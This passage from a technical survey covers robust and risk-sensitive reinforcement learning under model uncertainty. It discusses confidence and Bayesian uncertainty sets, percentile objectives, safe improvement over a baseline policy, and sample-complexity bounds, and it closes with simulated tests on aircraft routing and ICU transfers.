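| L1 bound | 15.6% | 6.3% | For any true rate and sample size |
| Exact interval | 7.0% | 3.1% | For any true rate and sample size |
| Likelihood | 6.0% | 3.0% | Approximately, for large samples |
| Bayesian ball | 6.1% | 3.0% | If the prior is right |

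The Bayesian approach is more useful when the designer has relevant prior knowledge. Suppose experience with similar ledges is equivalent to observing 10 falls in 500 crossings. After 2 more falls in 100 crossings, the ball extends only to a fall rate of about 3.1%, and the robot takes the ledge. But if this ledge is more dangerous than the earlier ones, the true rate may well lie outside the set.

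A 95% guarantee also means different things for the two kinds of set. A confidence set treats the true probabilities as fixed and the data as random, so 95% of the datasets that the engineer might have collected would produce a set containing the true probabilities. For a Bayesian set, 95% is the degree of belief, given the prior and the observed data, that the set contains this particular system's true probabilities, which are treated as random while the data are fixed.

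### Sets that fit the plan

All these sets protect against errors that may not matter. For the ledge, the worst case is always the highest fall rate, so the lower end of the interval doesn't affect the plan. With 2 falls in 100, allowing the whole 5% error at the upper end lowers the upper limit from 7.0% to 6.2%.

Petrik and Russell extend this idea to whole MDPs. They point out that a confidence set gives a valid lower limit for every policy and every value function, when the planner needs one only for the policy it ends up using. Their algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), works as follows:

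1. Start with some guess for the value function.
2. For each state and action, draw distributions from the posterior and compute the expected next value under each one. Find the level that all but a share $\delta/(SA)$ of these values exceed.
3. Build a small L1 ball that contains at least one distribution whose expected next value is at or below that level. If there are several value functions, the ball must do this for each of them.
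4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls, which gives a new value function.
5. Stop if the balls also meet the requirement for the new value function. Otherwise add it to the list and go back to step 2.

The resulting set may not contain the true probabilities. The computed value is still a valid lower limit with probability $1 - \delta$ under the posterior, but only for the policy that the algorithm returns. The algorithm may never stop by itself, in which case the designer can use the ordinary Bayesian balls instead.

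In a test with one action and five possible next states, Petrik and Russell set the confidence level to 95% and counted how often the computed limit exceeded the true value. The limits from the L1 bound and the Bayesian balls never did, so they were more conservative than necessary. The RSVF limit exceeded the true value in about 5% of cases, as intended. In two full MDPs, RSVF again gave the tightest limits, but no method's limit exceeded the true value, so even RSVF was too conservative there. The single-action tests favoured the Bayesian methods, because Petrik and Russell drew the true probabilities from the same prior that those methods used.

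### Percentile objectives

A designer can also do without a set and ask directly for a return that the policy will probably achieve. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study this objective:

$$\max_{\pi,\, y}\; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\bigl(\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}[G] \ge y \,\big|\, \text{data}\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

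where the probability is over the possible models $P$. This is value at risk applied to model uncertainty. For $\delta = 5\%$, the agent maximises the expected return that its policy reaches under 95% of the models, weighted by how plausible they are.

The percentile is less pessimistic than a rectangular set because it bounds only the total return, not each fall rate separately. Suppose the robot has fallen 20 times in 1,000 crossings on each of two ledges, and the two fall rates are unrelated. A robust planner that divides the 5% error between the ledges assumes a fall rate of about 3.1% on both, so taking the ledge twice is worth about 13. But the two rates are unlikely to both be that high, and with a uniform prior the expected return is at least about 14 with 95% probability.

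However, optimizing the percentile objective is NP-hard, so *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) approximates it with a robust MDP. If the uncertainty set holds 95% of the posterior probability, a policy's worst-case value over the set can't exceed its percentile value, so the approximation is conservative. The percentile objective also places no limit on how badly the policy does under the remaining 5% of models.

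### Learning shared parameters

Each set so far estimates every transition distribution from its own samples. If the designer knows that several transitions depend on the same unknown quantity, the data for one also provide information about the others. Using all of their data to estimate that quantity is called *parameter tying*. In the simplest case, the transition probabilities are equal. Suppose ten ledges are known to have the same fall rate, and each has had 2 falls in 100 crossings. Estimating the rate separately for each ledge gives an interval of 0.2% to 7.0%, before correcting for the use of ten intervals. Pooling the data gives 20 falls in 1,000 crossings and a single interval of 1.2% to 3.1%, which needs no such correction.

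Schnitzer and colleagues extend it to probabilities that are related but not equal. In one of their examples, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability of success is $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$, where the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known and the channel reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are not. The method first computes an exact interval $[l, u]$ for each such expression from the counts. Each interval then restricts the reliabilities:

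$$l \le v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 \le u.$$

The reliabilities that satisfy all these restrictions form a region that contains the true reliabilities with probability at least $1 - \delta$. This region can tighten the limits even for a position the rover has never visited. For example, if one reliability lies between 80% and 90% and the other between 60% and 70%, a position that depends equally on both must have a success probability between 70% and 80%.

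Because the same reliabilities affect many states, the uncertainty set isn't rectangular and is hard to plan with. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge it to a rectangular one. They recommend doing this by finding the lowest and highest value that each expression can take within the region, which requires two linear programs per expression. The planner then uses these values as the ends of ordinary intervals. It ignores the dependence between states, but the intervals are still tighter because that dependence was used to compute them.

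They compared this version with parameter tying alone, using 100,000 simulated runs per model and 99.9% confidence. The table shows the guaranteed lower and upper limits on the value of the true model's optimal policy, for the largest instance of each of three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameter tying alone | With shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mars rover (probability of success) | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |
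| Aircraft (probability of success) | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
| Betting game (expected reward) | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |

For the rover model, which has 1.7 million states, computing time rose only from 2,169 to 2,306 seconds. The method is less practical when there are many different expressions. On one benchmark with about 185,000, it did not finish within two hours.

These gains depend on the designer knowing the correct relationships. The method partially checks this, because the region is empty when no set of parameters fits all the intervals. If the assumed relationships are correct, this happens with probability at most $\delta$, so an empty region is strong evidence that they are wrong. The designer can then go back to the separate intervals. However, a wrong relationship can also leave a nonempty region, and the guarantee then fails without warning.

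### Falling back on a trusted policy

Where data are thin, a robust planner may reject a good action because its worst case is so bad. Often there is an alternative, because a hospital or company already has a policy in use and mainly wants to be sure that a new one won't be worse. Petrik and colleagues call a policy *safe* if its true expected return is at least that of this baseline policy $\pi_B$. They maximise the guaranteed improvement:

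$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\; \bigl(\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}[G] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi_B,P}[G]\bigr).$$

Keeping the baseline gives an improvement of 0 under every $P$, so the best guaranteed improvement can't be negative. The chosen policy is therefore safe if the true probabilities lie in the set.

The objective above compares both policies under the same probabilities, which can change whether a new policy is accepted. A more common test accepts a new policy only if its worst-case return is higher than the baseline's best-case return. In an example by Petrik and colleagues, the baseline earns 0 on the first step and a new policy earns 1. Both then go through the same uncertain state, which adds either 10 or −10. The new policy's worst case is −9 and the baseline's best case is 10, so the common test rejects the new policy. But the new policy is better by 1 whatever happens in the uncertain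 state, so the objective accepts it.

The best policy for this objective may have to choose actions at random. Suppose one action improves on the baseline by 1 under the first of two possible models and by 0 under the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any improvement, but choosing each with probability 0.5 guarantees an expected improvement of 0.5.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even when the set is (s,a)-rectangular and the task is only to compute the guaranteed improvement of a given new policy over the baseline. The opponent has to choose a single table of probabilities that is bad for the new policy and good for the baseline. These aims can conflict in states that both policies visit, so the opponent can't choose the worst probabilities one state at a time.

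Their approximation assumes that the estimated probabilities are exact for every action the baseline takes. The baseline's return is then the same for every model in the uncertainty set, and the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP that a planner can solve in polynomial time. The planner departs from the baseline only where another action looks better despite its uncertainty. The assumption is reasonable if the data come from running the baseline, since its actions then have the most samples. But the approximation no longer guarantees safety if the estimates for the baseline's actions are wrong.

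Petrik and colleagues tested the approximation on a grid that models how customers interact with a website. With few samples, a planner that trusted the estimates could do significantly worse than the baseline. The approximation reliably produced safe policies and did significantly better than the other methods, including a standard robust planner that kept the baseline unless its new policy passed the common test. The data came from random actions instead of the baseline, so the experiment did not depend on especially good data about the baseline's actions.

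In a second test, the agent bought and sold electricity using a battery. The battery's physics were known, so the only uncertainty was how the price moved between ten levels. The approximation gave the best results in most cases, and a robust planner without a baseline did about as well as one that treated the estimates as exact. These results are averages over only five runs.

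## Do these methods need an accurate model of the system?

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) review earlier safety methods for MDPs with discrete states, citing two papers each on risk-sensitive learning, robust MDPs and safe exploration. They conclude that all these methods "require an accurate probabilistic model of the system". If so, the methods would suit only systems that engineers already understand well.

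How accurate the model must be depends on what the method uses it for. A method may need transition probabilities as an input, precise values for those probabilities to find a good policy, or only a complete list of possible outcomes.

Berkenkamp and colleagues' method learns to control a physical system safely, for example without letting a pendulum fall. It uses a statistical model that predicts the next state with an error margin. The safety guarantee requires that, with high probability, the true next state lies within that margin for every state and action. They call such a model well calibrated. The method also needs smooth dynamics and an initial policy that is safe near the target.

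The model's best guess can be wrong as long as the error margins around it are right. In one simulated test, the initial model gave the pendulum too low a mass and no friction, yet the pendulum never fell during learning. The formula for the margins includes a limit on the size of the model's error, which the designer has to know. Because this formula gives conservative margins, the experiment instead used a fixed multiple of the predicted error, which gives high confidence for each state separately but not for all of them together. Similarly, a robust MDP's nominal model can be wrong, but its uncertainty set must contain the true probabilities.

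### Computing a policy without the probabilities

One of the six papers that Berkenkamp and colleagues cite contradicts the literal claim that these methods need an accurate model of the system. Geibel and Wysotzki present a form of Q-learning that never uses the transition probabilities, and they point out that the designer doesn't need to know the system's equations or the distribution of its random inputs.

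Another of the six, *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (2013), by Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Huan Xu, also uses samples, but its purpose is to plan in models with too many states to store their values in a table. It approximates the robust value function with a weighted sum of features and fits the weights to sampled transitions. The designer still has to supply the uncertainty set.

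Ordinary Q-learning can be made robust as well. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) derives robust versions of it and of two related algorithms. The version in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) is easy to follow because of its simple uncertainty set. With probability $1-R$ the next state follows the nominal model, and with probability $R$ the opponent picks any state it likes. The worst-case value of what follows an action is then

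$$(1-R)\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + R\,\min_{x} v(x),$$

where $x$ ranges over all states. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Take an action $a$ in state $s$, and observe the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. Look up the value of the next state, $v(s') = \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, and the lowest value of any state in the table, $v_{\min}$.
3. Compute the target $r + \gamma\,[(1-R)\,v(s') + R\,v_{\min}]$.
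4. Move $Q(s,a)$ a small fraction of the way towards the target.

The worst-case value depends on the unknown probabilities only through an average, so for a given table the targets are right on average and the agent never has to estimate the probabilities.

Suppose a fall is worth −100 and reaching the far side of the last ledge is worth 10. With a nominal fall rate of 2%, the ledge's estimated value settles at 7.8 when $R = 0$, 6.72 when $R = 1\%$ and 5.64 when $R = 2\%$. If the designer trusts the path completely and sets $R = 0$ there, the robot switches to the path in the last case, when the ledge has $R = 2\%$.

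If $R$ is the same for every action, the term $\gamma R\,v_{\min}$ is the same everywhere and cannot influence any choice. The problem is then an ordinary MDP with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$, which makes the agent more short-sighted but not more careful. To get useful caution, the designer has to specify where the nominal model is unreliable, which requires knowledge about the system.

Exponential utility is harder to learn from samples. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, explain that the logarithm in the certainty equivalent biases sample-based estimates. The certainty equivalent estimated from a single crossing of the ledge is just the observed return, 10 or −100. Averaging many such estimates gives 7.8, the risk-neutral value, whatever $\beta$ is.

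The remedy is to average $e^{-\beta G}$ first and take the logarithm at the end, but $e^{-\beta G}$ can be too small or too large for a computer to store. With $\beta = 1$ and a return of 200, it is about $10^{-87}$, far below the smallest positive number that single precision can represent. In a pole-balancing task, learning the exponential values directly found the best policy at only one of four settings of the risk parameter. Granados and Pacheco's version, which stores logarithms and rescales the updates, found it at all four.

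### Where the samples come from

A model-free algorithm doesn't need to be given the transition probabilities, but it still depends on a model if it learns from a simulator. Geibel and Wysotzki say that their agent must have access to simulated or empirical data. Their tank was simulated, so the risks they measured are only as accurate as its equations and inflow distributions. If an engineer programs a 2% fall rate into a simulator when the true rate is 4%, Q-learning converges to the same wrong value that a planner would calculate from the 2%.

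Many theoretical results assume a *generative model*, a simulator that can return a sample transition from any state and action. An engineer can use it to sample from a dangerous state thousands of times without having to reach it. An agent that learns by acting has to reach the state before it can sample from it.

Learning on the real system avoids the simulator's errors, but the agent then has to experience the accidents it is supposed to prevent. At a fall rate of 2%, the 500 or so crossings that the robust planner needed before it chose the ledge would mean about ten falls, and the 6,900 it needed with the looser L1 bound would mean nearly 140. That might be acceptable for cheap robots, but not for cars with passengers. Berkenkamp and colleagues likewise point out that random exploratory actions in a self-driving car would almost certainly lead to a crash.

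Records of past operation are a fourth source. They cause no new accidents, but they contain only the situations that earlier policies led to.

### How precise the probabilities must be

A small error in the model can reverse a risk-averse agent's choice. At $\beta = 0.01$, the last ledge has a certainty equivalent of 6.07 if the fall rate is 2.0% and 5.88 if it is 2.1%. The path is worth 6, so the robot takes the ledge in the first case and the path in the second. Its choice switches at a fall rate of 2.04%. If the true rate is 2%, the engineer would need more than half a million crossings, with over 11,000 falls, to show that the rate is below 2.04%.

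This example exaggerates the problem, because the two options are almost tied. A robot that takes the ledge at 2.1% does only 0.12 worse than one that takes the path. The certainty equivalent is also not much more sensitive than the risk-neutral average. Near 2%, one more percentage point worsens the certainty equivalent by about 1.9 at $\beta = 0.01$ and the average by about 1.1.

Stronger risk aversion causes a more serious difficulty because it lowers the fall rate at which the ledge becomes acceptable. The table lists this rate for several values of $\beta$. The last column gives the number of crossings without a fall needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is lower.

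| β | Ledge is better below a fall rate of | Crossings without a fall needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 3.6% | 81 |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 146 |
| 0.02 | 1.0% | 288 |
| 0.05 | 0.09% | about 3,300 |
| 0.1 | 0.0008% | about 365,000 |

A very cautious robot can choose the safe path without knowing the exact fall rate on the other route, because almost any plausible rate is too high. It needs a precise estimate only to justify taking the risk. If every option carries some rare danger, however, the agent has no safe default and has to compare very small probabilities.

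### How much data exponential utility needs

Sample complexity is the number of samples an algorithm needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. This avoids the problem of near-ties, because either choice is acceptable if the difference is below $\varepsilon$. An upper bound is a number of samples that is enough for a particular algorithm on every MDP of the given size, while a lower bound is the least that any algorithm needs on the hardest MDPs.

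For a risk-neutral agent with a generative model, the answer is roughly

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^3},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and each reward lies between 0 and 1. This formula, like those below, leaves out constants and logarithms. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the *effective horizon*, about the number of steps that matter to the agent. It is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

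*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025), by Oliver Mortensen and Mohammad Sadegh Talebi, gave the first such bounds for an agent that applies exponential utility afresh at each step with discounting. The lower bound is

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2 \beta^2}\, e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)},$$

so the data requirement can grow exponentially with the horizon. Their upper bound had twice the exponent. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential factor is about 22,000 in the lower bound and 485 million in the upper one.

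In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (October 2026) analysed the same algorithm more carefully and proved an upper bound with the same exponential factor as the lower bound. The remaining gap is polynomial in the horizon. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from an equal number of samples for each state and action, then plans as if the estimates were exact.

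Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, study an agent that has no generative model and learns from complete runs of $H$ steps. For small $\varepsilon$, their lower bound is

$$\frac{SAH}{\varepsilon^2}\, e^{\beta G_{\max}},$$

where $G_{\max}$ is the highest total reward that any run can bring. Their algorithm matches it up to logarithms when $\varepsilon$ is small. A long run therefore need not be hard. If a run of 100 steps can earn at most 5, the exponential factor is $e^{5\beta}$ instead of $e^{100\beta}$.

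The exponential arises in the proof because the agent has to find the one combination of time, place and action that slightly reduces the chance of failure, when that chance is only about $e^{-\beta H}$ to begin with. A risk-averse agent gives such rare failures so much weight that the difference matters, but it has to try each combination a very large number of times to detect the difference. The ledge table shows the same effect on a small scale.

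In *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026), which followed in November, the agent has only a fixed set of records. Both the upper and the lower bound again contain $e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}$. They also grow with a measure of how poorly the data cover the states and actions that the best policy would visit. If any of these never appear in the records, the guarantee fails however many records there are. The upper bound grows further if the best policy visits some state only rarely, but the lower bound does not, so this extra growth may be avoidable.

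Other risk measures require fewer samples. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) covers a family that includes exponential utility and CVaR, again applied at each step. For CVaR, the number of samples grows with $1/\alpha^2$, which is 400 at the 5% level and 10,000 at the 1% level, so the requirement is large but not exponential.

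They also show that some objectives can't be learned at all. Each measure in the family has a utility function, and if that function is minus infinity for some losses, no number of samples is enough for every MDP. The worst possible return is one such measure. A million crossings without a fall don't rule out a fall rate of one in a billion, and at that rate the worst possible return is still −100.

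### How much data robustness needs

A robust planner has to estimate the nominal transition probabilities before it can protect against deviations from them. Whether robust planning takes more data than ordinary planning depends on the shape of the uncertainty set, according to *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023), which assumes a generative model and an (s,a)-rectangular set.

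For balls based on *total variation*, which is half the L1 distance, robustness never needs more data. With radius $\sigma$, the number of samples is about

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\min\Bigl\{\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\, \frac{1}{\sigma}\Bigr\},$$

which matches the lower bound up to logarithms. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, this is a tenth of what an ordinary planner needs. The reason is that the opponent can move 10% of the probability to the worst state at every step. No state can then be much better than the worst one, so there is less for the planner to get wrong.

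The $\chi^2$ divergence gives a different result. It is the average squared relative error of the probabilities,

$$\sum_{s'} \hat{p}(s') \Bigl(\frac{p(s')}{\hat{p}(s')} - 1\Bigr)^2.$$

When the uncertainty set has a radius of about 1, a robust planner needs more data than an ordinary one, by a factor roughly equal to the effective horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that factor is about 100.

The ledge example shows why the shapes differ. With total variation, a fall rate of $p$ becomes at most $p + \sigma$, so an error in $p$ changes the worst case by the same amount. With the $\chi^2$ divergence, it becomes up to $p + \sqrt{\sigma p(1-p)}$. At $\sigma = 1$, a nominal rate of 0.01% gives a worst case of 1.0%, and a nominal rate of 0.04% gives 2.0%. A robust planner using $\chi^2$ therefore has to distinguish two very small probabilities that an ordinary planner could treat as equal.

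All these figures concern the error in solving the robust problem around the nominal model. They do not show whether the real system lies within the uncertainty set. A designer with unlimited simulator data could solve the robust problem exactly and still have chosen a radius too small to include the real system.

### Learning robustly by trial and error

Robust learning can be impossible without a generative model. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that learns only by acting in the training environment but must do well in every environment within a total-variation ball around that environment.

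Suppose the robot never lands in the gully below the ledge during training, but a gust could blow it there in use. The gully has two exits, one of which is a trap. A designer with a generative model can simulate what happens at each exit, but a robot that learns only from its own experience can't find out which one is the trap, however long it trains.

Lu and colleagues measure the loss by *regret*, the gap between the best achievable worst-case return and the worst-case return of the agent's policy, summed over $K$ training runs. For any algorithm, they construct a problem where the regret is at least proportional to $\rho H K$, where $\rho$ is the radius of the ball and $H$ the number of steps per run, so the average loss per run doesn't shrink with experience. They call this the curse of support shift. It also affects states that training can reach but almost never does. They also report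 an essential error in the proof of an earlier paper that claimed efficient learning in a similar setting.

Their way out starts from a formula for the worst-case average of a value function $V$ over the ball:

$$\max_{\eta}\Bigl\{\eta - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\eta - V)_+\bigr] - \rho\,\bigl(\eta - \min_s V(s)\bigr)_+\Bigr\}.$$

The expectation uses the training probabilities, which the agent can sample. Only the lowest value, $\min_s V(s)$, may depend on a state it has never visited. Lu and colleagues therefore assume that this lowest value is zero. The assumption holds, for example, if rewards are never negative and a fall ends the run. The agent then already knows the worst thing the opponent can do. Their algorithm needs about

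$$\min\{H,\, 1/\rho\}\,\frac{H^2 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

runs, which again falls as the radius grows. They apply it to stock control under shifting demand, where an emergency state that nothing can leave has the required value of zero.

The assumption works because it gives the agent the missing knowledge in advance. If the agent treats falling into a gully as the end of the run, it never learns to climb out, even if the gully has a safe exit.

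Lu and colleagues also show that the problem disappears if the opponent can only multiply training probabilities by a limited factor. Step-by-step CVaR limits the opponent in this way, so a CVaR agent can learn from interaction. But this opponent can't cause any transition that has zero probability in training, so the gully stops being a difficulty only because the agent ignores it.

The same applies to later work with $\chi^2$ and KL balls. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, need no assumption about the lowest value. For $\chi^2$ balls of radius $\sigma$, their algorithm needs about $H^5(1+\sigma)SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which matches their lower bound up to logarithms. For KL balls, the upper bound is

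$$\frac{H^5 e^{2H^2} S A}{P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability that the best robust policy encounters in training. The exponential factor is about $10^{87}$ for a run of only ten steps. Their lower bound does not contain it, so it may be a product of the proof, but it does contain $1/P_{\min}$.

Only states that training never reaches have no effect on these sets, although Ghosh and colleagues remark that this is true of rarely visited states. If the best robust policy encounters an outcome with a probability of 0.01%, the factor $1/P_{\min}$ is at least 10,000. The lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this factor on the hardest problems.

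*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) bases its lower bound on the same imbalance. In its hard example, the agent is more likely to reach a certain state in the worst case than in training. The loss from acting badly in that state depends on the worst-case probability, but the agent gathers experience there only at the lower training probability.

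### Outcomes that never occurred

If the robot has no recorded falls in 10,000 crossings, a KL ball of any size allows only a fall rate of 0%. With one recorded fall, a ball with $\kappa = 0.0022$ allows a rate of up to about 0.13%, although the two records are almost the same evidence.

The designer can choose a distance that admits unseen outcomes, such as the L1 distance or the reversed divergence, but an L1 ball treats all unseen outcomes alike. With a budget of 0.02, the opponent can add a 1% chance of a fall to any step, on the path as well as on the ledge. Over 100 steps, that gives a 63% chance of at least one fall. If the robot has never fallen on either route, the worst-case value is 8.9 for the ledge and 4.94 for the path, so the robot takes the ledge just as it would without the ball. To account for the difference in risk, the designer has to specify that falls are possible on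 the ledge and impossible on the path, which can't be determined from the data.

A ball based on the reversed divergence, $D(\hat{p} \,\|\, p)$, shrinks as data accumulate. After 100 crossings without a fall, the usual 95% cut-off allows a fall rate of up to 1.9%, and after 10,000 such crossings, only 0.019%. But this ball too lets the opponent assign that probability to the worst state in the model, even if the robot cannot reach that state from where it is.

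Another option is to add imaginary observations before estimating the probabilities, as a uniform prior does. With one imaginary fall and one imaginary safe crossing, 100 real safe crossings give an estimated fall rate of 1/102, or about 1%. This works for two outcomes but not for a thousand, because if all 100 real transitions led to the same next state, the other 999 states would still receive about 91% of the probability.

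Each of these methods needs a list of possible outcomes and some judgement about which are plausible from each state. If the model has no state for an outcome, the uncertainty set cannot include it, whatever distance measure or radius is chosen.

### Hidden variables and wrong rewards

A probability estimate can be accurate on average and still mislead the agent. Suppose the ledge is wet on 20% of days. The fall rate is 8% on wet days and 0.5% on dry ones, which averages 2%. After 10,000 crossings spread over many days, an engineer who doesn't record the weather sees about 200 falls and calculates a 95% interval of roughly 1.7% to 2.3%. This interval contains neither actual rate, and more data would only narrow it around 2%.

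The designer could widen the set to include 8%, but the ledge would then have a worst-case value of 1.2, so the robot would take the path every day. If the state includes the weather, the robot can take the ledge on dry days and the path on wet ones, for an average value of 8.76. Widening the set can protect against a hidden variable, but only by making the robot act every day as if conditions were bad.

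Geibel and Wysotzki faced this problem when controlling a tank. The time alone doesn't show whether the tank is about to overflow, but a record that the outlet has stayed closed so far indicates that the risk has risen. They therefore added past actions to the state of the controller that can't observe the tank level. For the controller that can observe it, adding past levels to the state often improved the results because successive inflows were correlated. Their algorithm learned without transition probabilities, but they call the design of the state space the crucial point.

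Shi and colleagues leave uncertain rewards out of their analysis but say they would be straightforward to include. This holds when the designer knows what to penalise but not by how much. If the penalty for a fall could be anywhere from 100 to 300, the planner can use 300, which lowers the value of the last ledge at a 2% fall rate to 3.8. Using the worst-case penalty doesn't help with a kind of damage that the reward function omits.

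Berkenkamp and colleagues' claim therefore needs correcting. Some of these methods can compute a policy without transition probabilities, and robust methods can tolerate errors in the probabilities they use. But a safety guarantee for the real system requires either samples that represent it or an uncertainty set that contains it. The state must also include what affects the danger, the reward must account for the harm, and the possible outcomes must include accidents that have not yet happened. The precision required depends on the objective, and strongly risk-averse agents can need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the horizon.

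## How have these methods performed in tests?

A test of a cautious policy should measure how much it improves on an ordinary policy when the model is wrong, and how much performance it loses when the model is right. Researchers have measured the improvement more often than the loss, and mostly in simulation. Cautious policies usually cope better with changed conditions, but how much better varies a great deal with the kind of change and the ordinary policy used for comparison.

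### Routing aircraft around storms

In *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong planned a simulated flight whose direct route crosses a possible storm. The flight covers 360 nautical miles and takes 45 minutes without a detour. The storm zone is a strip across the route just before halfway, 8 miles wide and 384 miles long. Every 15 minutes the pilot gets a weather update and can change course. If there is a storm in the strip, it has an 80% chance of still being there at the next update. If the strip is clear, there is a 25% chance that a storm will have appeared by then. The planner looks for the policy with the shortest expected flight.

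The usual practice at the time was to treat a forecast storm zone as closed, which adds 51.5%, or about 23 minutes, to the flight time on this route. An ordinary MDP planner accounts for the chance that the storm will clear, which cuts the expected delay to 8%, or less than 4 minutes, if its probabilities are correct. If those probabilities are wrong, Nilim and colleagues estimate a delay of at least 25%, or 11 minutes.

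Their robust planner uses a likelihood-based uncertainty set, built from 100 past observations of each kind of weather. They report that it had "almost 10% less delay" than the ordinary planner when the probabilities were uncertain. They probably mean percentage points, since they describe the drop from 51.5% to 8% as 43.3% less delay. Most of the reduction in delay compared with the usual detour therefore came from planning with probabilities, and robustness added a smaller improvement. Computing the robust plan took 8.3 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for the ordinary plan.

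It is unclear how large the errors in the probabilities must be for this improvement to occur. Nilim and colleagues vary the size of the set but don't say which size they used for their main figures. By their formula, the 95% set extends only about 3 units of log-likelihood from the estimate, while their comparison extends more than 100. Errors that large are practically impossible if the 100 observations are representative. But they may be unrepresentative, because official storm forecasts at the time had a 75% false alarm rate and detected only 28% of storms.

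The experiment also doesn't measure how much time a robust planner with a larger uncertainty set might lose when its estimate is right. The robust planner matches the ordinary one when there is no error, but only because its set then contains nothing except the correct estimate. The example has a single storm that doesn't move, and each additional storm doubles the number of weather states.

### Moving patients to intensive care

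Patients on a general ward sometimes deteriorate suddenly and need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. In records from 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California, about 48% of these patients died. Doctors could transfer high-risk patients earlier, but intensive care beds are limited. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues used about 175,000 hospital stays from these records to study when to make these early transfers in *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020).

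Their MDP follows a single patient. The state is one of ten severity levels, which the hospital's warning system updates every six hours, and the choice is whether to transfer the patient now. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the best policy transfers everyone at or above some severity level. The robust policy's threshold is never higher than the ordinary one's. With their chosen rewards, the ordinary policy transfers patients from level 6 upwards and the robust policy from level 5, which raises the share of patients who get an early transfer from 10.2% to 27.1%. The robust policy is cautious by intervening more often, because the worst case is that patients on the ward deteriorate faster than expected.

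Grand-Clément and colleagues also simulated a whole hospital with a limited number of intensive-care beds. They first drew 20 sets of transition probabilities at random from the 95% confidence intervals. Mortality differed from its estimated value by 3.8% on average and by 8.8% at most. They then used the worst probabilities from three uncertainty sets. Two of the sets link the severity levels through eight shared factors, as in the r-rectangular sets described earlier, and the third is (s,a)-rectangular.

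| Transition probabilities | Change in mortality |
|---|---|
| Random draws from the confidence intervals | 3.8% on average, 8.8% at most |
| Worst case, narrower set with shared factors | 18% to 23% higher |
| Worst case, wider set with shared factors | 40% to 50% higher |
| Worst case, (s,a)-rectangular set | 40% to 50% higher |

These effects are large for intervals only about 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points wide, but a patient's risk in any six-hour period is usually small too, and the error recurs every period. Random draws understate the danger because independent errors mostly cancel out. The rectangular set probably overstates it, since its worst case lowers the chance of recovery and raises the chance of death at every severity level at once. Grand-Clément and colleagues consider this unlikely and expect the true worst case to lie between those of the two linked sets. However, in one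 of the wider linked set's worst cases, 20 of the 130 probabilities fall outside their confidence intervals, one of them by a wide margin.

The simulation also shows that uncertainty about the same probabilities leads to more early transfers when the goal is the best outcome for one patient, but fewer when the goal is to avoid filling the unit. Suppose the hospital wants the lowest mortality possible while keeping average occupancy of its intensive-care beds below 72%. Based on the estimated probabilities, it would transfer patients from level 5 upwards, but occupancy would reach 74% in the worst case from the narrower linked set. A manager who plans for that case would start at level 6, which keeps occupancy at 71.9%.

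Grand-Clément and colleagues tested these policies only in simulation. They had to choose the rewards by hand and acknowledge that the thresholds depend strongly on that choice. They also searched for the worst-case transition probabilities in the single-patient model, so results for the whole hospital could be worse than those in the table.

### Randomised simulators and trained opponents

A walking robot's state consists of many joint angles and speeds, so a planner can't list its transition probabilities in a table. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent the policy and its values, and trains them on simulated experience. Researchers usually change what the agent experiences during training instead of solving for the worst case in an explicit uncertainty set.

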